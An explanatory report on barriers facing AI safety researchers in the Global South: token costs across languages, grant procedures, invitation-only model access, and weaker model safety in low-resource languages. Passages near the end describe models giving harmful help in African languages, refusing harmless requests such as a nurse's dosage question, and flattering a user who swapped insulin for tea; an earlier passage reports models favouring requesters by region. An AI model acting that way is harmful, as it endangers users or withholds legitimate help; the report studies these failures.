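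Researchers noticed the effect on prices early. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier finding about English and Japanese to 21 more languages. That year, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers have since introduced tokenizers with larger vocabularies, which have helped some languages far more than others.

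*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports the best recent measurements for South Asia, based on 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The ratio for each combination is its total number of tokens divided by the total for the same sentences in English. A ratio of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens, and so costs twice as much at the same price per token.

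With the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4, Bengali took 5.90 times as many tokens as English. With the newer one, which OpenAI's software also assigns to GPT-5, it took 1.72 times as many. The ratio for Hindi fell from 4.78 to 1.57. For Odia, the main language of the Indian state of Odisha, it fell from 12.48 to 5.01, so Odia still costs almost three times as much as Bengali. For Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, the ratio rose from 12.76 to 13.72. With the newer tokenizer, an average English sentence in the set took 26 tokens, while its Bengali translation took about 45 and its Santali translation about 358.

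Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, which used to make model use much cheaper. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Bengali in Latin letters needed about a third as many tokens as Bengali script. With the newer tokenizer, it needs 96% as many, so it saves almost nothing. A safety researcher couldn't choose a script based on price anyway, because a model may refuse a request in one script and answer it in the other.

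*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports ratios on the same OpenAI tokenizer of 1.35 for Hausa, 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba and 7.36 for Amharic. These are not quite comparable with the Indian figures, because Somide compared tokens per word, whereas Arimbur and colleagues compared total tokens for the same text. An Amharic translation tends to have fewer words than the English text, because one Amharic word can express what takes several in English. If it had 700 words for every 1,000 in English, the same text would cost about 5.2 times as much, not 7.36. Somide's figures therefore probably overstate the extra cost for languages with long words, such as Amharic and Zulu.

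The comparison between tokenizers is safer, because the words are the same each time. The Amharic ratio on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, was 2.47, about a third of OpenAI's. Arimbur and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Sarvam 105B, a model built for Indian languages, needed at most 2.5 times as many tokens for any of the 25 languages as for English. High ratios are therefore avoidable, and result from choices about vocabulary and training text. Someone building an app may be able to choose a model with lower ratios, but a researcher who wants to know how GPT-5 behaves in Amharic has to pay for GPT-5's tokens.

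Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, so both studies leave these models out of their main results. Both companies offer tools that count the tokens in a text. A team can use them to estimate the cost of its prompts in advance, but it can only guess how long the answers will be.

It is less clear whether people who pay for more tokens also get worse answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word tended to go with lower accuracy, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the tests. Somide found almost no correlation for GPT-4o across 15 languages. Wolof had a low token ratio and low accuracy, while Amharic had the highest ratio and middling accuracy. The amount of training text probably affects accuracy more. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found that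 translation quality between English and 29 other languages closely followed each language's share of a large public collection of web pages (correlation 0.86). Teams working in Santali and other languages with little text online may well face both problems, paying more for answers that also need more checking by native speakers.

### The cost of one test

The cost of running a test is the number of prompts multiplied by the cost of each, which is input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price. For example, 10,000 English prompts, each with 300 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would use 3 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. If a new frontier model cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the test would cost $12 for input and $100 for output, or $112 in total.

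The table applies the ratios that Arimbur and colleagues measured to this example, assuming that the model has a tokenizer like GPT-5's and answers in the language of the question.

| Language | Tokens relative to English | Cost of 10,000 prompts | Runs from a $1,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $112 | 8.9 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | $176 | 5.7 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | $193 | 5.2 |
| Punjabi | 2.62 | $293 | 3.4 |
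| Odia | 5.01 | $561 | 1.8 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 13.72 | $1,537 | 0.7 |

For Hindi and Bengali, a team could absorb the extra cost by repeating the test fewer times. In Odia, the grant covers only one complete run, so the team can't check whether the results are stable, and in Santali it doesn't cover even one.

An automated judge adds to the bill because it has to read every prompt and answer. If it also reads 500 tokens of English instructions each time and returns a 50-token verdict, scoring adds $62 in English and $85 in Bengali, bringing the totals to $174 and $278. The relative gap narrows slightly because the instructions and verdicts are in English in both cases.

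Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, change the cost much more because developers generally bill for this reasoning as output. If the model used 2,000 reasoning tokens per prompt, the English run would cost $512 before scoring. If it reasoned in English regardless of the question's language, the Bengali run would cost $593, only 16% more. Reasoning can therefore make the test far more expensive for everyone while reducing Bengali's relative disadvantage.

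These sums are large compared with some researchers' salaries. Early-career researchers in Nigeria can earn less than $200 a month, and many pay for their own research materials. For someone earning $200 a month, the English run without a judge would cost more than half a month's pay. The same run in Yoruba would cost about $207 using Somide's ratio, more than a full month's pay. Three repetitions in both languages would cost about $960, nearly five months' pay. A professor in Ohio who earns $8,000 a month could cover that with less than four days' pay, and would probably have a grant for it.

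The exchange rate adds another risk for people paid in local currency. Somide gives rates of ₦900 to the dollar in January 2024 and ₦1,360 in June 2026, an increase of 51% in the naira cost of the same dollar charge. Somide calls this a depreciation of about 70%, but at those rates the naira lost about a third of its value. A researcher who budgeted for the test in naira at the January 2024 rate and paid at the June 2026 rate would have run out of money two thirds of the way through.

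### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

The high cost of testing may be temporary, because prices for a given level of capability are falling quickly. List prices that Arimbur and colleagues collected on 5 November 2026 partly support this. The 10,000 English prompts would cost $57.50 on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and $10.75 on GPT-5 mini, a newer and generally stronger small model. The same prompts in Bengali would cost about $18 on GPT-5 mini, which someone on $200 a month could just about afford.

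Discounts can lower the bill further. Some developers charge less for requests that can wait, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, halves its prices outside peak hours. Benchmark runs can use these discounts because nobody needs the answers right away. Discounts for repeated input help less, since output made up $100 of the $112 cost in the first example.

Cheaper models are most useful when any capable model will do, such as for drafting prompts, or for scoring answers if native speakers check a sample. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether a new frontier model gives fraud advice in Bengali has to test that model, and prices for the main models have not fallen in the same way. The 10,000 prompts would cost $53.75 on GPT-5, the main model of August 2025, only 7% less than on GPT-4o. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for both, and GPT-5 may use more of them because it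 reasons before it answers.

Researchers who wait for a model's price to fall miss the period soon after release when tests are most valuable, because many people are starting to use the model and its flaws are least known. By the time the model is cheap, its developer may have replaced it or shut it down, as happened to Akinode and colleagues with two versions of Grok.

Teams with little money can use a smaller sample instead. Under the table's assumptions, 500 Bengali prompts would cost less than $10 on the new frontier model. That sample would be enough to estimate a refusal rate to within about four percentage points, which would reveal any large gap between Bengali and English. Cost therefore doesn't prevent such a test, as long as the payment goes through.

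Small samples can miss rare failures. If a model gave dangerous help in one of every 1,000 requests, a test of 500 prompts would find no cases about 60% of the time, whereas a test of 10,000 would find about ten.

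## English-language applications and their review

A $1,000 grant would pay for most of the tests priced above, but in practice researchers have to apply in English and may wait months for an answer.

### The language of forms and guidance

Google has had the clearest language rule. In April 2024 advice on applying for cloud credits, it told researchers that applications "must be in English" and limited proposals to 500 words, excluding references.

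OpenAI and Anthropic state no language rule in the published descriptions of their safety programmes. OpenAI describes its programme in English and takes applications through SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside website where applicants open an account and describe their research question and how they would use the models. A lecturer in Dakar could write her answers in French, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone would read them, so English is the safer choice. She would then need enough English to explain a research project. An earlier OpenAI form, for example, asked for research questions, any hypotheses, a brief research design and the role of the API, all in one answer.

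Translated guidance is patchy. Anthropic offers its help centre in 12 languages, including French, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. These are working languages in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but none of the 12 is an African or South Asian language, such as Swahili or Bengali.

OpenAI has partly translated its web pages for ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, its programme of free subscriptions. On 7 August 2026, the Bengali page had its title, introduction and main argument in English, but its sections on benefits, training and how to apply were in Bengali. The Telugu page and the Spanish page for Latin America were split the same way. The English text was mostly promotional, so a Bengali reader could still learn in her own language which institutions were eligible and what she had to submit.

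However, the translations are useful only while they are current. In August they described the programme's original terms, but OpenAI sets out the November terms in English on its help page. Someone who used the August text to prepare a November application would have followed outdated rules.

OpenAI has also translated part of the application form for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved businesses and security professionals, rather than academics, its most advanced models for security work. The Spanish version has headings and declarations in Spanish, but the contract, which is the part that could cost the applicant most, is in English. The applicant declares in Spanish that her organisation accepts this contract, which requires the organisation to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone misuses the access, without the usual limits on how much it could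 owe.

### The wait for a decision

OpenAI reviews applications to its safety programme in March, June, September and December. Staff judge whether the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities. Successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. Google accepts applications for cloud credits at any time and generally decides within six to eight weeks.

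Suppose a developer releases a new model on 1 July and a researcher in Dakar applies to OpenAI the same day. OpenAI reviews her application in September and, if it approves her, her credits arrive in October or November. If it turns her down and she applies again, the next review is in December, and she can't expect credits before January. By then the model is at least six months old, and its developer may have replaced it. Both companies let applicants buy API access in the meantime, but this is little help to those who applied because they couldn't pay.

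Anthropic's schedule is faster, but it reports receiving thousands of applications a month and promises to review all of them carefully. If two employees spent a full working week on 3,000 applications, they would have about a minute and a half for each. Anthropic doesn't publish its staffing, so the actual time could be much longer. But a hurried reviewer may well mistake an awkward sentence for a weak idea, which makes fluent English more valuable than the programme's criteria suggest.

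A shorter form wouldn't necessarily be fairer. In May 2024, Anthropic asked for only two or three sentences about the research plan, along with the applicant's institution, role, most relevant alignment research and any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles. It promised to get in touch within a few business days. This form required less English, but it gave reviewers little to judge besides the applicant's record. A first-time researcher with a good idea would probably do better with a page to explain it, even in a second language.

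### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI emails applicants after the review, and they can also check their status online. This improves on the earlier form, under which OpenAI contacted only the people it had selected. OpenAI doesn't say whether the email gives reasons for a refusal.

Anthropic does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, so they have to infer the refusal from silence. Applicants whose approval email was lost could wrongly assume they had been refused too, unless they checked their account for credits. In Anthropic's separate AI for Science programme, a researcher who misses an email can lose the grant, because Anthropic may choose someone else if they don't respond within five business days.

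Some Google applicants may have similar trouble. In *How Can I Follow Up on a Gemini Academic Program Application?*, a post on Google's developer forum, an applicant reports finding no way to check an application's status or contact the team. One person's experience is weak evidence of how Google treats applicants generally.

An unexplained refusal does more harm when nobody near the applicant has ever succeeded. Suppose a lecturer in Kampala applies to Anthropic and hears nothing. The right response depends on the reason, which she does not know. If her topic was not a priority, she might need a new one. If her plan was vague, she might need a clearer one, and if the reviewer doubted that she was a real researcher, she might need better proof of who she is. If there was not enough money that month, she might only need to send the same application again.

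A colleague who has won the grant could show her a successful application and help her narrow this down in an afternoon. Without such a colleague, she has to experiment. If she had four changes to try and made one per round, finding the fault could take a year of OpenAI's quarterly reviews. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, which should be quicker, but it invites people to reapply only if "significant time has passed" and doesn't say how long that is.

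A rejected applicant may also give up too early. Anthropic presumably rejects most applicants, since accepting thousands a month at $1,000 each would cost it millions of dollars. Researchers who know several past winners, and several people who failed at first, are likely to treat a rejection as ordinary bad luck. Someone who knows none may conclude that the company doesn't want applicants from her country, much as one Nigerian customer concluded about OpenAI when API payments kept failing. This is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by comparing how often rejected applicants reapply from universities with and without a previous winner.

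Anthropic says it does not reply because of the number of applications. That number justifies not writing thousands of personal letters, but applicants could still be given a standard reason such as "off topic" or "plan unclear". The reviewer has already made that judgement and could record it in seconds for software to send. Developers have a better case for not explaining failed identity checks, since doing so would help people improve their fake identities.

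### Bias in similar decisions

Outsiders cannot measure bias in these programmes without acceptance figures by country. The nearest evidence is on how academics respond to requests from strangers. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) summarises experiments in which Ibrahim and colleagues emailed researchers to ask for paywalled articles or datasets. Requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive the articles than those with German names. For datasets, the requester's institution mattered more, and those at institutions in the Global South were less likely to receive the data.

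The dataset result is probably the more relevant of the two, because OpenAI's staff also have to decide whether an unfamiliar institution is genuine. But a professor answering email has no written criteria and no duty to reply, whereas a developer's reviewers have a budget to spend on research and, at OpenAI, a stated interest in applicants with few resources. The experiments therefore make it plausible that reviewers favour familiar names and institutions, but they do not show how strong this tendency is or whether OpenAI's stated preference outweighs it.

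Research on peer review supports a similar but weaker conclusion. AlDahoul and colleagues cite studies in which single-blind reviewers, who know who wrote a paper, favoured famous authors, top universities and top companies, though the size and consistency of the effect varied by field. They also note that evidence of bias related to country or institution is sometimes weak.

Access programmes resemble single-blind review because the developer has to know applicants' identities to prevent fraud. The developer could still have one employee check identities and another score the proposals with names removed. This would be easy for a short research plan but harder for a form about the team and its past work.

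### An experiment with models as gatekeepers

A developer that receives thousands of applications a month could also use a model to sort them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything about these programmes indicating that they do this, but AlDahoul and colleagues offer some evidence of what might happen if they did. They told five models to act as a professor who had received requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV.

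In a pilot, each model received one realistic email at a time, from someone in either the Global North or the Global South. The models approved every request, so to reveal any preferences, the researchers then made each model choose between two people of the same academic rank, one from each region. They paired 32 countries in the North with 80 in the South and tried both orders of presentation, three resources and four ranks, for 307,200 prompts.

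The last column below gives their estimates for two people from countries with equal income per head.

| Model | Chose the Global South, all pairs | Chose the Global South, equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large proprietary models mostly favoured requesters from poorer countries rather than southern requesters in general. When the southern country was ten times richer, the odds of these models choosing its requester were nine to ten times lower. They chose requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but those from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates much less often. The two small open-weight models favoured northern requesters, and income had little or no effect on their choices.

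The order of the names also affected the choice, especially for Llama, which chose the first person in 95% of prompts when the northerner came first and in 55% when the southerner came first. Averaging the two orders largely removes this effect. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination.

This does not show that Claude or GPT would help a Kenyan applicant win API credits. The models had no proposals to compare, and the study did not test whether they mark people down for imperfect English. A reviewer with two different proposals might give little weight to the applicants' countries. The results also can't separate the effects of a model's size and its training, so they don't show that small models in general prefer the North.

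The difference between the pilot and the main experiment may be more useful, since the models' preferences appeared only when they had to turn someone down. A programme that can fund every sound application would leave less room for such preferences than one that ranks applicants, as Anthropic's AI for Science does by giving credits to the highest scorers. If a developer used a model for this ranking, it could rerun the same applications with the countries changed and check whether the scores changed.

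### Whether AI writing tools solve the language problem

AI writing tools have probably removed most of the work of putting an application into English. A researcher can write 500 words in Spanish and have a free chatbot translate them in seconds. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for preparing grant applications. Academics who need this help often write in Spanish, French, Portuguese, Indonesian or Japanese, which have plenty of digital text and are handled fairly well by models. A Wolof speaker at a university in Dakar is likely to write up her research in French, so a model's poor Wolof needn't stop her from applying.

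A French-speaking applicant who uses a chatbot to translate her application into English still has to check the translation, which is hard if her English is weak. The translation might replace the name of a specific local fraud with "online scam" and lose what makes the project new. Asking the chatbot to translate the text back into French would catch some of these errors. A chatbot can also suggest what reviewers want, but its suggestions are guesses based on public information, while a past winner can show her an application that succeeded.

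Applicants may also be unsure whether they are allowed to use AI to prepare their proposals. Anthropic requires AI for Science applicants to warrant that the application contains only their "original work". Using a model to translate one's own proposal seems compatible with that, but having it design the study is more doubtful, and a cautious applicant might avoid AI help altogether. A sentence in the rules permitting translation and language editing would resolve this uncertainty.

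It is uncertain whether reviewers penalise prose that seems machine-written, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't address this in their published programme descriptions. A reviewer who has read hundreds of smooth, similar proposals might start to distrust them, and applicants who used a model to translate would find it hardest to rewrite the text in their own style. Even without a penalty, reviewers can learn less about an applicant from good English once everyone can produce it. They may then rely more on publications, institutional reputation and name recognition, which a lecturer in Kampala is less likely to have.

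## Personal contacts and invitation-only access

Researchers can get API credits through a good application, but not access to an unreleased model or permission to break the usage policy. Anthropic gives unreleased models to a few chosen partners, and permission to break the policy usually starts with a request from an employee who already knows the researcher.

### An exemption that starts with an employee

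Safety researchers often have to send prompts that would look like abuse from anyone else. A Bengali fraud study might consist almost entirely of requests for help with crimes. Anthropic takes action whenever the rate of violations in an organisation's prompts reaches a set threshold, even if Anthropic funds the research. Such work can still succeed, as Islam and colleagues' use of Claude shows, but a team that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether it will keep its account until the study ends.

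Anthropic grants exemptions from its usage policy. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can tell that person what she needs, and the employee can start an internal approval process. If Anthropic approves the request, it labels her account accordingly. Approval isn't guaranteed, but a researcher with no collaborator at Anthropic has nobody to start the process. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) also allows contracts that adjust the restrictions for government customers.

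Safety researchers who think OpenAI has warned or suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre. This route requires no personal contacts, but researchers can use it only after the warning or suspension has interrupted their work.

Anthropic has "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" for unreleased models. These are separate from its researcher programme, whose help page gives no way to apply for a partnership.

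Some special access is open to people without personal contacts at the company. Anthropic invites people who study jailbreaks to apply to its bug bounty, which pays for such research. In June 2026 it also announced a program on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cyber abilities (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A researcher in Dhaka who finds a trick that defeats the filters could use either program. Both are less suitable for measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice in response to plain Bengali questions, because those questions involve no trick. Anthropic also has a form for requesting certain retired models in special cases, at the standard price, which could help a team finish a study after its model is retired.

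### How researchers meet people at developers

Most people get to know a developer's staff by working at the company, studying under someone who has worked there, writing a paper with them or meeting them at a conference. Residencies and fellowships near the developers' offices combine several of these. A doctoral student in Berkeley may have a former classmate at Anthropic and a supervisor who can introduce her to others, while one in Dhaka is more likely to have to email a stranger.

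Distance makes a close collaboration harder to start and maintain, though many researchers do work together online. A 9 a.m. call in San Francisco takes place at 7 or 8 p.m. in Nairobi, depending on the season. Staff are also more likely to take a chance on someone whose work they have discussed in person.

Conferences are an obvious place to make contacts, but the trip is expensive. If flights, a hotel and registration cost $3,000, an early-career researcher in Nigeria earning $200 a month would need 15 months' pay. Many conferences offer travel grants, but these don't help researchers who can't get a visa. In 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in Vancouver. A refusal meant missing a week of chances to meet people from much of the industry. These cases are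 too few, and from only one year, to give a refusal rate for the field.

Organisers can avoid some of these visa refusals by moving the event. ICLR, another of the main conferences, met in Kigali in 2023, which made the trip easier for many African researchers. Japanese and South Korean researchers can generally make short visits to the United States without a visa.

A residency gives people more time to build a relationship but usually has stricter immigration requirements. The 2025 terms of Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers required fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. An excellent candidate living in Nairobi without that right would have been ineligible.

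### Who received the restricted models of 2026

In 2026, developers restricted several of their most capable models to selected partners, and their choices give some idea of where their contacts are. Most of these partners were companies protecting software or developing drugs, so this is only indirect evidence about access for safety researchers at universities.

In April, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, through a partnership called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's page *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations, which the page does not name.

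The model cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits. At those prices, the test of 10,000 English prompts described above would cost $700, compared with $112 on the example model. A university team would therefore have needed credits as well as an invitation.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the organisations or countries, but the press has reported some of both. Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* repeats a list from the Financial Times, which cited unnamed sources. The list, which may be incomplete, has 14 countries: India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and eight in Western Europe. India is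 the only one in the Global South.

South Korea's participants are the best documented. Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative* reports that SK Telecom confirmed it had joined and that the science ministry joined through the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix also joined.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that a small group of "alpha testers" would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) does not name the testers or their countries. Fortune (2026) described them as a handful of partners.

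GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences, has a more explicit geographical rule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic laboratories at US universities can apply for a plan with free seats. Laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI before they can request access. eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind* names five organisations involved in testing or the initial release: four American (Amgen, Dyno Therapeutics, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific) and one Danish (Novo Nordisk).

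| Restricted release | Organisations publicly named | Named organisations outside North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April launch | 11 launch partners, named by Anthropic | None |
| Project Glasswing, June expansion | None by Anthropic in its announcement; several in the press | Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, all from press reports |
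| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber work | None by OpenAI in its announcement | Unknown |
| GPT-Rosalind, first release | Five, in the press | None |

The developers' own announcements of these releases name no partner outside North America and Europe, but the Korean reports show that this doesn't mean there were none. Outsiders therefore can't count such partners or check whether a developer has kept its promise to include more countries. In June, for example, Anthropic said it intended to expand its geographical reach "much further" and to give priority to safety testers, among others.

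In April, the heads of three Indian digital payments companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*. One97's founder had what he called an urgent call with Anthropic, whose representatives asked what One97 would do with the model. The call didn't guarantee access, but it let him make his case and learn what Anthropic wanted to know, a chance researchers don't get when their applications for credits fail.

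### The security case for small groups

The developers have good reasons to start with a few partners they know. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. One malicious tester could do great harm with such a model, and would still have any working exploit after the developer closed the account.

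Even if every tester is honest, a larger group is harder to protect. If each partner independently had a 1% chance per year of having its login details stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. A developer can reduce the risk by checking each partner's security, but this takes staff time and is easier with a company whose security team the developer already works with.

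Early access for a few can also protect many others. In June, Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Most phones in Nairobi run software from Google or Apple, so their owners benefit if those companies fix flaws in that software before attackers find them. Giving the model to Google first may well do more for the average Kenyan than giving it to a Kenyan university.

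This argument is weaker for software that only one country depends on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A payment service with 40 million users would fall well below that figure, even if half the adults in its country relied on it.

The developers have also begun to accept applications from people they don't know. In August, OpenAI opened two levels of cyber access to approved individuals and organisations anywhere it can verify them (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The higher level, Daybreak Red, includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, and has required individuals to use a hardware security key since September.

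Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, organisations can apply for any of three tiers, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. Individuals on a paid plan can apply only for the lowest tier, which still includes the newer Mythos 5.1. So a freelance security researcher in Nairobi can now get some access to a Mythos model without knowing anyone at Anthropic, if she passes the checks. But the programme is for cybersecurity, so a linguist testing a model for harmful answers in Kiswahili would have no grounds to qualify.

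### Country and acquaintance as evidence of trust

For the most dangerous models, an applicant's country can matter directly. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give up its access. These concerns are sensible, because a government could order even an honest laboratory to hand over its account. But Anthropic doesn't list the countries where it considers this risk too high, so an applicant in Dhaka has to guess whether Bangladesh is one of them. For the top tier, Anthropic reviews every new organisation with the US government, so a foreign applicant's relations with that government also carry some weight.

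The rule for GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is harder to justify on security grounds. The principles for assessing institutions in OpenAI's *Request access* concern public benefit, oversight and secure systems, including a named person responsible for safety. A laboratory in Nairobi or Tokyo could meet all of these and still be ineligible for the academic plan, while one in Ohio could apply. Oxford is ineligible too, so the rule doesn't single out the Global South. OpenAI may have started where it can most easily verify universities. If so, it is using a university's location as a substitute for checks that it could make elsewhere with some extra effort.

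OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme partly addresses these barriers by sponsoring API access for projects that help defend against biological threats. OpenAI invites academics, among others, to apply. The programme may help a public health laboratory in Kenya, but not a plant genetics laboratory.

The Korean partners show how hard it is to tell whether a company was chosen for its connections or its merits. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom had all recently invested in Anthropic. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government* calls the inclusion of Samsung and SK hynix a natural extension of that relationship. But those two companies make much of the world's computer memory, and millions of people use SK Telecom's network, so Anthropic might have chosen all three anyway. Their investment probably made it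 easier to start talks.

An employee who has worked with a researcher for a year has seen how she handles harmful material, which a reviewer can't learn from a form, and he risks some of his own reputation by vouching for her. But the lack of such a relationship is almost no evidence of whether someone is trustworthy. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, raises the same problem in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), asking who defines "legitimate" users and what this means for researchers outside Western institutions.

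An exemption from the usage policy for a released model is also much less dangerous than access to Mythos. A study of fraud advice in Bengali needs Anthropic to tolerate many harmful prompts, but doesn't need it to switch off the filters for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic could accept a reference from a university ethics board or a national AI safety institute, such as Kenya's or Japan's, instead of one from its own staff. It would have to check the referee, but one referee could vouch for many researchers.

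Developers could also let outsiders test an unreleased model without giving them direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the most risk, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result, such as a patch. By the same reasoning, a safety research team in Dhaka could send its 879 prompts to the developer, which would run them on the unreleased model and return the answers. The team would find some failures before release, though it would have to trust the developer to run the test properly and couldn't easily follow up on a surprising answer.

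### Building ties from the other side

Researchers in the Global South have set up their own ways to meet developers. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine learning meeting in Africa, began in Johannesburg in 2017 with about 300 participants. Its founders included Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, who then worked at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. This let African students meet researchers from a leading developer without travelling to North America or Europe. Masakhane, the African language network, builds similar ties through shared projects.

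The Indaba covers machine learning as a whole, while the ILINA Program in Nairobi specifically supports Africans who want to do research on AI safety and governance. It can give a new researcher colleagues, feedback and a record of published work, which would help with an application even if nobody at a developer knows her. Some international fellowships also provide a mentor. MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, pairs participants with experienced safety researchers, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a mentor may be the "close collaborator" that Anthropic's exemption requires, but participants who go to Berkeley need a visa.

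These efforts plausibly improve access, but attendance figures don't measure this. Someone who meets a DeepMind researcher at the Indaba might gain a co-author, a job or nothing beyond the conversation. People who win competitive fellowships might have found a contact without them. Organisers could ask participants a year or two later whether they had obtained credits, a policy exemption or an unreleased model, and who had helped them. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's own contribution.

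Some participants will get access by moving. A Kenyan researcher who joins a developer in San Francisco after a fellowship gains the personal contacts and access described in this section, and may sponsor former colleagues' access requests. But her university in Nairobi loses a researcher, and its access then depends on whether she stays in touch.

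## Safety failures in languages other than English

Many researchers outside North America and Western Europe want access to check whether models are as safe in their own languages as in English. In 2023, models were often less safe in those languages. Some recent models handle plain harmful requests almost as safely in several African languages as in English, but they still write those languages worse than English. The best evidence on false answers comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

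A safety test has to distinguish three kinds of failure. A model can give a harmful answer, such as a script for a scam. It can refuse a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is dangerous. Or it can give a false answer that puts someone at risk, such as telling a patient that a useless remedy works.

A model can do well on one safety measure and badly on others. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would never give a harmful answer. Garbled replies, which Azime and colleagues often saw in African languages, also distort the results. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof. It refuses 40, gives usable help with 20 and answers the other 40 with gibberish. The model is 80% safe if every reply without usable help counts as safe, but only 40% safe if only refusals count.

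Even an accurate count of refusals misses some safety failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that multilingual benchmarks usually treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying. If a user mentions that he has replaced his insulin with a herbal tea, there is no request to refuse, but it would still be a safety failure for the model to congratulate him.

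### Why English safety training carries over poorly

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on sample requests paired with the answers they want. Most of this material is in English. *Uhura*, a benchmark for African languages (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024), cites estimates that English makes up over two thirds of the data used to teach models to follow instructions, while each African language makes up 0.01% or less of commonly used collections of training text. Developers rely on the model to learn a general rule, such as not helping with fraud, and to apply it in every language it can read.

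Some models have trouble understanding languages other than English. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on school mathematics problems in African languages. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, solved 3.9% of them. It solved 33.4% when the problems were first machine-translated into English, so much of its trouble was with the language rather than the arithmetic. A model that can't follow a word problem in Twi probably can't tell a threat from a joke in that language.

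Other models seem to detect harmful requests but answer them anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues for this explanation from a study of three open models in 23 languages. Results for AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, fit it fairly well. Azime and colleagues found that it was the best open model at telling safe from unsafe requests in those languages, with an F1 score of 90.6%, but its own replies to such requests scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety. The two scores measure different things, so this evidence is suggestive at most. The three models in the 23-language study also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models may work differently, and outsiders can't check without access to their internals.

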